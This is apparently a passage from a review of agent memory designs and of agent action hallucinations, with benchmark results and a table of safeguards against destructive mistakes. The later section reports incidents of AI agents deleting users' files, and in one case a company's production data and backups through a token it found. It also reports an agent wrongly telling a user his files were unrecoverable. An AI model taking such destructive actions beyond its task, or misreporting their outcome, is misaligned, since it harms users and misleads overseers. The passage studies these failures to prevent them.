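*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses the loss of detail when software shortens a long history. The system divides an agent's working notes into five types: user preferences, tool observations, facts about particular things, the agent's own judgments, and outputs it may reuse. Each note can link to other notes and to the original tool result. At the start of a new request, the agent sees a one-line summary of each earlier note and opens the full version only if it needs to.

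In one example, a user books hotel A for $200 and wants to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. The price of B later falls to $160. The agent opens its record of the earlier decision and follows the link to the cancellation terms, which include an $80 fee. Switching would cost $240, so the agent keeps the booking.

Like StateMem, FlowState can mark a note as replacing an earlier one. It does not let the agent edit or delete notes from previous requests, so a wrong update cannot erase the original evidence.

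With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlowState raised the success rate on 50 simulated airline service tasks from 58% to 78% and used 61% fewer tokens than using the full history. On retail service, the rate rose from 73.7% to 81.6%. The gains were smaller on tasks spread over several sessions. FlowState completed 8 of 150 shopping tasks, compared with none using the full history, and 2 of 270 travel plans, compared with one. But it raised the share of correct steps in the shopping tasks from 21% to 43%.

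When one variant of FlowState showed every earlier note in full, the shopping agent got slightly more steps right (44.7%) but used more than twice as many tokens. When another variant used fixed rules to create notes only at the end of each request, the share of correct steps fell to 32.1% and the agent completed no shopping tasks. Opening notes on demand therefore mainly saved tokens in the shopping tasks, while updating them during the work improved the results.

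### Can a written belief be hallucinated?

In all three systems, a language model writes the entries, so an entry can be false. Suppose an agent fails to create the folder `archive` and receives an error, but records that the folder exists. The table gives the likely result for each system, inferred from its design.

| System | What happens to the false entry | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
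| PoS | The Sentinel compares it with the error and should object | The Sentinel misses the conflict, or the agent rejects the objection |
| BeliefMem | The memory stores it with a score, perhaps next to the opposite conclusion | The model gives it a high score and never records the alternative |
| FlowState | The software accepts it if its identifier and links are valid | The agent never opens the error message |

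Of these methods, only PoS checks whether an entry is true, but its Sentinel uses the same model as the agent and may miss the same errors. FlowState's software checks only an entry's form, though a link to the original result makes the entry easier to correct later. BeliefMem makes uncertainty visible, but only if the model was uncertain when it recorded the entry.

If the tool had returned no output, none of the three systems would have had evidence against the false entry, and the agent would have had to check the disk. LongHorizon-Harness, one of the alternatives in Luo and colleagues' tests, has an auditor that can query the environment. It still scored lower overall than PoS on every benchmark, perhaps partly because those queries counted toward its limit on actions. One extra query is usually worthwhile before an action that the agent can't undo.

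### Limiting the damage when the belief is still wrong

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, the agent deleted a year of constitutional law notes and Baude's entire current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, this was possible because of Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

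The cause is unknown because, Cross reports, neither the model nor the software connecting it to the files is public. The agent may have misread the request, used a faulty tool or made some other mistake. It blamed its own carelessness when it apologized, but that doesn't settle whether this was an action hallucination. The agent was wrong about the outcome, however. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) quotes a message telling Baude that the files could not be restored. The agent may have considered only the copies on the computer.

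Several measures could have prevented or limited the loss. The table applies each to Baude's request.

| Measure | How it would help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The software lists the files it will change or delete before it does anything | The list omits indirect effects, or nobody reads it |
| Staging copy | The agent works on a copy of the notes, and Baude replaces the original after checking it | The copy contains links to the originals |
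| Narrow permissions | The agent can write only to the old lecture notes | A larger task needs wider access |
| Confirmation | The software asks Baude before any deletion | The request looks harmless, or Baude approves it out of habit |
| Separate backup | Baude restores the deleted files | The backup is out of date, or the agent can delete it too |

A staging copy can fail to protect the original files. In the September loss of 48,000 files, the agent's script reached the originals through junctions in the test copy. A useful preview would have had to follow each junction and show where the files were. The project's Git history was not a safe backup, because the script could reach it too. Cross also describes a reported case in which a coding agent found an access token that gave it control of the production data and backups of a company called PocketOS, then deleted them.

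Permissions are useful because they don't depend on the agent's beliefs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Software that allowed the agent to delete only folders it had created during that session would have blocked the command. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because the agent may be wrong about which files it covers.

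Confirmation prompts work best when the software shows the action's actual effect. In step 4 of the `archive` example, the message "Rename jan.pdf to archive, because no such folder exists" would reveal the problem. As with reviews of a detector's alarms, it makes sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo.

The evidence for these measures comes mainly from incidents and from an understanding of how the measures work. There appear to be no controlled trials of how much damage each one prevents, or of how often people approve a harmful action after seeing a preview. Baude's case shows that a separate backup can rescue files, but we can't tell from such stories how often backups work, because people who lose everything may be more or less likely to publicize it than people who recover their files.

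Restoring a backup cannot recall an email or a payment, so the software has to check the recipient and the amount against current records before sending either.
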